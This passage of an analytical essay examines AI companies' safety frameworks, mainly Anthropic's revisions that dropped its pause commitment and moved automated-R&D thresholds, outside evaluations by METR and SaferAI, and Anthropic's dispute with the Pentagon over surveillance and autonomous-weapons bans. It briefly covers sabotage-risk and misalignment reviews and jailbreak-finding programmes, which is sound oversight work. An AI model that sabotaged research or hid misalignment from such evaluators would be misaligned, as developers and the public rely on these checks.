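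Anthropic called the revision minor. It reasoned that the danger from known biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights, and that few employees could steal them. This argument is only partly convincing, because a single employee who put the weights on the internet would give everyone an unguarded model. The change may still have been sensible, since stopping a skilled insider is very hard. But Anthropic made it in the last days before it had to meet the standard, and outsiders could not tell whether it would have met the original version.

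### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent, so the low scores partly reflect how demanding the scale is.

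Almost every company failed to state in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development. In the same month, METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy contained such conditions at all, while SaferAI graded how well a company had specified them. A vague promise to stop was therefore included in METR's count but received a low grade from SaferAI.

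### The end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The company kept its existing protections and changed what it promised for more dangerous models.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably careful | A lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace |
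| Protecting weights from hostile states | The company's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry | One company may be unable to achieve it alone |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels, each with its own required standards | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to the industry | Lists of controls are too rigid |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals | The public and governments need a fuller picture |

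In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued mainly that society's risk depends on what all developers do together. It said that if it paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

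The argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence restrains its rivals. Suppose two careless developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic adds one. If Anthropic stops and the rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls from five points to four. A lone pause raises the total only if Anthropic's research and example had been lowering the rivals' combined risk by more than one point. That is possible, especially if governments listen to whoever builds the best models, but Anthropic gave no figures for the risk it adds or for its effect on rivals.

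The second argument was that staff would be more willing to report dangerous abilities honestly if the finding were separated from the penalty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought the old policy had put them under pressure to find that their models had no such abilities.

Anthropic also said it had hoped that governments would act as models became more capable, but that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. On the highest level of security, it cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had judged that defending model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance would be easy, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

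Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must match their safeguards before continuing. Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. The burden of proof has also shifted, because doubt about a model required stricter safeguards under the 2024 policy, while doubt about competitors now means that Anthropic need not delay.

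### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He defended it by saying that sufficient regulation did not look likely and that even the level 3 protections had taken great effort. Critics replied that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and some argued that the commitment had been stronger than the company now suggested.

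Anthropic's own words support the critics. It had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In the summary of its October 2024 revision, it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment", although the same revision greatly widened the escape clause in a footnote. A reader of the summary would have thought the promise was intact. The charge that Anthropic misled people is stronger than the charge that it broke a promise, because the footnote already allowed exceptions and the company changed the text before it had to choose between pausing and using the clause.

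Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), first reacted negatively to the new policy but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

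Williams and Freund's three options don't include a pause of fixed length. Anthropic could have promised to pause for, say, thirty days whenever a model crossed a threshold. This would have been much less burdensome than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could have checked it by counting days. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

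They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in exchange. They noted that if the real obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it was.

### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's released models and some that only its staff use. The company must describe the dangers that remain after safeguards and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. It must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. If its case for continuing relies heavily on competitors being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. Under the earlier escape clause, Anthropic could have used that argument without their approval.

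The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everything outsiders had found through its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company completed the work on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. Another goal was only to launch some security research projects. Anthropic did so within weeks, then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

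The jailbreak goal suggests that a company may work hard on a target it is free to miss. But staff chose these goals because they expected to reach them, so the record provides little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a goal required it to delay a profitable model.

Later revisions in 2026 tightened some oversight provisions and loosened others. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a say in choosing the reviewers. This increased the trust's formal power, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted part of a public Risk Report. It also reduced the staff entitled to see the unredacted version from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

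In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. The new wording covers models that can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. This requires a more capable model, but the threshold now includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said the change better matched the danger it had in mind.

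The difference mattered for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic placed the model below this threshold, even though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That judgement is easier to defend if the threshold requires a model to replace a specialist than if it only requires a model to help.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research and development (R&D). The fear is that if AI speeds up the work of building better AI, the better AI will speed it up further, and capabilities will grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic added this threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025.

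| Version | When the threshold applies | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: a model can dramatically speed up effective scaling | At the lower level, make an "affirmative case" that it has found and reduced the main risks from models with harmful goals |
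| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Pursue its roadmap goals, and get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI is progressing twice as fast as it would without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
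| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

The lower level from 2025 was the first to cause difficulty. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the lower level and the duty to make an affirmative case. Its single new threshold matched the way Anthropic had previously measured the upper level.

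This is the clearest example of a company moving a threshold as a model approached it. Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite are partly persuasive, and its Risk Reports cover some of what an affirmative case would have. But a model's ability to do a junior researcher's job is a useful early warning, and the new policy had no equivalent threshold. Anthropic wrote that adding earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible.

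Evidence about Opus 4.6 was also thin. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating R&D was very low, citing a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

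Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers triple the computing power they use for training each year, and better methods triple what they get from it, effective compute grows ninefold in one year and eighty-one-fold in two. Doubling the rate would mean achieving the eighty-one-fold growth in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

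The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose the best rate Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much was ninefold growth a year, and that without AI growth would since have slowed to threefold because new ideas were harder to find. If AI tools keep it at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, because threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold. That would satisfy version 3.1's test of speed but not version 3.4's, since progress is no faster than before. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

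The stated reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, not steady progress. This is fair as a matter of definition, but the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models Anthropic assessed in its next Risk Report.

### A threshold met in a securities filing

The public version of that report came out in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

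Even a threshold of exactly two, which looks like a bright line, has to be checked against an estimate. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error does not show that the threshold hasn't been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

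METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Between August and October, a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

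The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers, but the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further than her colleagues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

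Anthropic was then preparing to go public. In the first week of November, it wrote in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the doubling can be either observed or expected by the company.

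Here Anthropic declared a threshold met before it was sure, which supports Karnofsky's view that companies report more honestly when a finding has milder consequences for them. But investors may also have welcomed the news. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A threshold is unlikely to restrain a company that is trying to reach it unless crossing it brings serious obligations.

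Meeting the threshold brought only light obligations. It makes a model "highly capable" under the policy, so Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Anthropic must also pursue roadmap goals, such as logging all its critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, though many of these goals were already under way. Anthropic recommends that developers at this point make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor their own senior staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it promises to do so itself only in the two situations in which it would delay.

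The declaration drew criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark, who condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). A week after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic filed a third amendment to its registration statement (2026), still planning to sell shares as soon as practicable.

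On 30 November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models after all. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

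Anthropic chose to delay. Version 3.1 explicitly left the company free to pause whenever it thought fit, but did not require it to do so in this case. The delay weakens the argument that a company in a close race cannot realistically stop alone, at least for a stop of six weeks. However, it does little to limit automated research, because the models that speed up Anthropic's research are the ones its own staff use, and a company can use a model internally without releasing it.

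### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of what the public knows about this threshold comes from METR, so the terms its staff work under matter a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that under the old terms Anthropic could block publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

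On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

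An evaluator working inside a company can see things that readers of its reports cannot, such as the gap between the public and private estimates in August. But the company's right to redact can still keep the evidence from everyone else. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for this subject in particular, since describing how AI speeds up research partly explains how to do it. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them.

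METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, whereas the law requires bank examiners to be present at banks and allows an HFEA inspector to obtain a warrant to enter a laboratory by force.

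## 2018 to 2026: company bans on military and surveillance uses

Besides setting thresholds, AI companies have banned some uses of their models. These bans avoid disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because nobody has to test how capable the model is. But a company can delete its own ban, as Google and OpenAI did. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two such bans, but Anthropic kept them.

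| Company | What it ruled out | Military money at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | $9 million for the contract that staff opposed, and up to $10 billion for a later one | Google published the bans in June 2018 and removed them in February 2025 |
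| OpenAI | "Weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No known contract before the change, and up to $200 million in June 2025 | OpenAI dropped the ban on military use in January 2024 and kept one on weapons |
| Anthropic | "Mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons" | A contract worth up to $200 million, and several hundred million dollars in expected yearly revenue | Anthropic refused to drop the bans in February 2026, and the Pentagon stopped using its models |

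### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its staff found out, thousands signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking for a promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

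In early June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June Pichai published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue. The list fell short of what the staff had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google had also described its Maven work as non-offensive, so it could have argued that Maven complied with the new ban. The surveillance clause depended on "internationally accepted norms", and governments have never agreed on what those norms are.

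The principles may have cost Google business at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. Four years later, with the principles unchanged, Google and three other companies won shares of JEDI's successor, which was worth up to $9 billion in total.

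Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In Kaplow's terms, Google replaced something like a rule with a standard. The staff who had won the ban were also in a weaker position by then. In April 2024 Google had fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

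### OpenAI's change of January 2024

OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" was the clearest of the three, because someone checking compliance could often just ask who the customer was. OpenAI removed it on 10 January 2024 when it rewrote its usage policies, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI described the rewrite as a clarification. It still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but said that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which the old wording seemed to forbid. OpenAI is not known to have turned down a military contract because of the ban, so the fact that the ban lasted until 2024 is not evidence that it was strong.

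OpenAI soon took on defence work. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, an arms manufacturer, improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes that included "warfighting" uses. In late February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that even OpenAI later called the deal confusing.

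Under the terms OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI called these limits red lines, but the weapons limit goes no further than existing law and policy, and the department writes that policy. The surveillance limit depends on what officials intended, which is very hard for an outsider to prove.

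### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records that Anthropic's policy for government users had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare and other uses since at least March 2025. The department did not object and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

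In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the two bans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, the day Anthropic published the policy that ended its pause commitment. Hegseth gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the department would stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. An official had already threatened, in remarks to Axios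 quoted by Scientific American, to make sure that Anthropic would "pay a price".

Amodei refused two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that Claude was essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer later conceded in court that the statement about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". It still prompted more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with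 worries, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled.

### "Mass" and "fully autonomous"

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. If Claude picked fifty targets and an officer approved them all within a minute, the system would fall outside this definition because a human was in the loop, although the officer had decided very little. Amodei's example of mass surveillance was combining legally purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of any person's life. He did not state how many people's records would make surveillance "mass", so it is unclear whether the term covers an analyst who might reasonably want to combine such records for two hundred suspects.

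The weapons ban was also conditional. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help improve their reliability. This resembles a capability threshold in reverse, because the ban would lapse once models became reliable enough. Only the surveillance ban rested on principle. But the under secretary who negotiated for the department said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call them to request an exception to one of the bans.

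Anthropic could not easily have detected a breach of its bans. It told the court that it could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the military's classified systems, and the department did not dispute this. The bans therefore depended on the customer keeping its promises and on how Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse requests.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the President's ban on 26 March 2026. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the department free to change suppliers, a right Anthropic had never contested. On 27 August she permanently struck down that designation.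 Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim".

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation. In April the court declined to suspend that designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

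A difference between the two laws partly explains the split. The one before Judge Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the Washington court covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. That explanation is plausible for the exclusion of Claude from military systems, but much less so for the President's wider ban, which would have stopped an arts agency from using Claude to design a website.

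The vague wording of the bans counted against Anthropic in Washington. The majority noted a dispute over whether they covered a military operation then under way abroad, which had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Judge Lin had given the same episode little weight. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a remark to another supplier, but nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop that use. A clearer limit would have left the department less uncertain, though the department would still have objected to any limit stricter than the law.

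On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Judge Karen Henderson had dissented, arguing that the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage a product, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. On 20 November Morse thought it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

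The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report, says the removal took about two months longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems. One was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's staff had protested against. The department has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead. Google's withdrawal in 2018 did not end Maven, and Anthropic's refusal is unlikely to stop the military from using AI as it wishes.

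Neither company had a law to rely on. Constantin points out that even the EU's prohibitions do not apply to systems used exclusively for defence. She also reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A company can still refuse a contract, but it now has less power to enforce a ban after delivery.

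### Why Anthropic kept the bans and dropped the pause

Clear wording does not explain the difference. OpenAI's ban was the easiest to apply, and OpenAI deleted it. Anthropic's two bans contain words as open to argument as many in its frontier safety policy. The bans had no published escape clause, so Anthropic could not weaken them by citing a careless rival, but this difference is small because Anthropic was willing to discuss exceptions.

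Cost explains more. Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars from the public sector in 2026. Earlier in February it had announced annualised revenue of $14 billion, so even $500 million would have been less than 4 per cent. An open-ended pause could have put most of the $14 billion at risk. But by the time Amodei refused, Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company affiliated with the department, which would have cost far more than one contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since put its lost business in the billions. Its leaders may have expected the courts to reduce the damage, as Judge Lin did. Even so, they accepted a serious loss to keep the bans, but gave up the pause commitment before it had cost them anything.

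Staff and public support probably helped. Most people can understand a refusal to let software choose whom to kill, while few could explain what an AI safety level is. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did Catholic theologians and retired military officers. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the court that dropping the bans would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". But dropping the pause commitment might have seemed to do the same, and Google's experience suggests that staff support can fade.

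The most convincing explanation is that refusing a use does not slow development. Anthropic justified dropping the pause by arguing that careless rivals would pull ahead while it stood still. Refusing the Pentagon lost it a customer, but it could go on training models at full speed. The argument about rivals also applied to the bans, since the department could buy from another company, and did. Anthropic seems to have been willing to refuse a use that others could then supply, provided that it stayed at the frontier.

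This explains how a company can keep such a ban, but not why it would, since Google and OpenAI could also have kept theirs without slowing their research. Those two companies chose when to change their policies and faced no public ultimatum. Anthropic faced a deadline and personal attacks from the President, so giving way would have looked like surrender. Hegseth's threats may therefore have made the bans harder to drop than a quiet offer of more money would have.

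The dispute between Anthropic and the government is an imperfect test of commercial pressure. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its business elsewhere. The government also branded Anthropic a security risk and threatened to compel it to deliver, partly to establish who controls military decisions. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company can keep its limits under coercion for nine months. Google's ban lasted more than six years, until a competitive market in which rivals were already selling to the same customer ended it.

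## What the cases share and where they differ

Lawmakers, professional bodies and companies have limited embryo research and AI in four main ways.

| Limit | Can outsiders see a crossing? | Who can change the text? | What did obeying cost? | What could replace the limited thing? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-day rule | Yes, if the laboratory records the starting day | Legislatures in some countries, ministries or professional bodies in others | Almost nothing until 2016, then experiments that scientists might have continued | Embryo models | No known breach. The ISSCR dropped its ban, but no country appears to have lengthened a legal limit |
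| Compute thresholds | Yes, with access to training records | A president, state legislatures or the European Commission | Testing, reporting and security work, but no halt | Models that gain ability from better methods, distillation or extra computation after training | A new president revoked the federal American threshold. The European one has stayed at 10²⁵ |
| Company capability thresholds | Rarely, without the company's help | The company | Safeguards, monitoring and some delays | Models that the company decides its threshold does not cover | Companies added safeguards to several models, but also loosened requirements that were about to apply |
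| Company bans on uses | Sometimes, but hardly ever on classified systems | The company | Nothing known at OpenAI, some contracts at Google, and billions by Anthropic's estimate | Another company's model | Google and OpenAI deleted theirs. Anthropic kept its two |

A limit could be easy to check and still not last, as happened with President Biden's compute threshold and OpenAI's ban on military uses.

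An explanation based on who controlled the text fits the record better. Parliament controlled the number of days in British law and kept it unchanged, while the ISSCR controlled its own ban and removed it on a panel's advice. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2022) groups laws and guidelines together when describing how widely countries have adopted the rule, but the difference between them matters a great deal for how long the rule lasts.

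There are exceptions. Anthropic could have deleted its two bans at any time but kept them at great expense. The European Commission has not amended the 10²⁵ threshold, though it could have.

For every limit in the table, there was also a substitute for what it restricted that its wording did not cover. Substitutes make a limit less effective, but they may help it last. A scientist who can study the formation of the body plan in an embryo model has less reason to campaign for a longer limit on embryos, and a defence department that can buy from OpenAI has less reason to keep fighting Anthropic.

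### An illustrative model

As an illustration, suppose a company gains G by crossing a limit. If it is caught, which happens with probability q, it pays a penalty P but keeps the gain, so it pays qP on average. It could instead spend A to get the wording of the limit changed. The limit holds only while G is less than both qP and A.

Let G be 10 and P be 15. If anyone can tell by counting whether the company has crossed the limit, q is 1. If the company judges this for itself, q is 0.4. The burden of changing the text is 20 if a legislature has to agree and 2 if the company can publish a new version.

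| Limit | G | qP | A | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable, legislature controls the text | 10 | 15 | 20 | Obeys |
| Self-judged, legislature controls the text | 10 | 6 | 20 | Crosses the limit |
| Countable, company controls the text | 10 | 15 | 2 | Rewrites the limit |
| Self-judged, company controls the text | 10 | 6 | 2 | Rewrites the limit |
| Countable, legislature controls the text | 40 | 15 | 20 | Crosses the limit |

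With these numbers, a countable limit is worth having only if the company can't easily rewrite it. When G rises to 40, even the countable limit that a legislature controls fails, although nobody has changed its wording, its penalty or the chance of detection. It would hold again only if the penalty and the cost of rewriting it were both above 40. A self-judged limit would need a penalty above 100, because the company expects to be penalized only four times in ten.

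For the fourteen-day limit, G was close to zero until 2016, so almost any penalty would have been enough.

Existing fines for AI companies are small compared with what the companies might gain. For a company with annual revenue of $14 billion, the rate Anthropic announced in February 2026, the maximum European fine of 3 per cent would be $420 million, or about eleven days' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be less than forty minutes' revenue. The European Commission can also restrict sales of a model, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

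The White House Accord requires outside auditors, who may raise q, but it has no penalties, so P is zero and qP is zero however good the auditors are. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. The audits could reduce danger by improving safety work, but they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

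The small model explains some cases only if P and A include more than money. American embryologists stopped at fourteen days without any legal penalty, so P has to include the disapproval of colleagues, funders and journals. Anthropic could have rewritten its bans quickly, so A has to include the anger of its staff and the embarrassment of giving in to a public threat. But with P and A defined this broadly, the model can explain almost any outcome afterwards if suitable values are chosen. It helps show how the quantities interact, but it can't predict which limits will last.

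### A race changes the gain

Embryo research is a small field. In Britain it needs a licence and gets most of its funding from universities, charities and public bodies. If a foreign laboratory grew an embryo for twenty days, a British laboratory would lose a discovery but could continue its other work. An AI company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors, so its gain from crossing a limit depends on what its rivals do.

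In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. They compete for a prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance. These figures describe a scenario, and Gan took several of the inputs from another group's worked example.

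In Gan's model, the comparison between acting alone and acting together is more informative than the percentages. When one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. This partly supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, since a lone pause achieves much less than a shared one. Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, but in the model slowing down alone still reduces the danger. The companies in the model all take the same care over safety, so it does not show what happens when the rivals are reckless.

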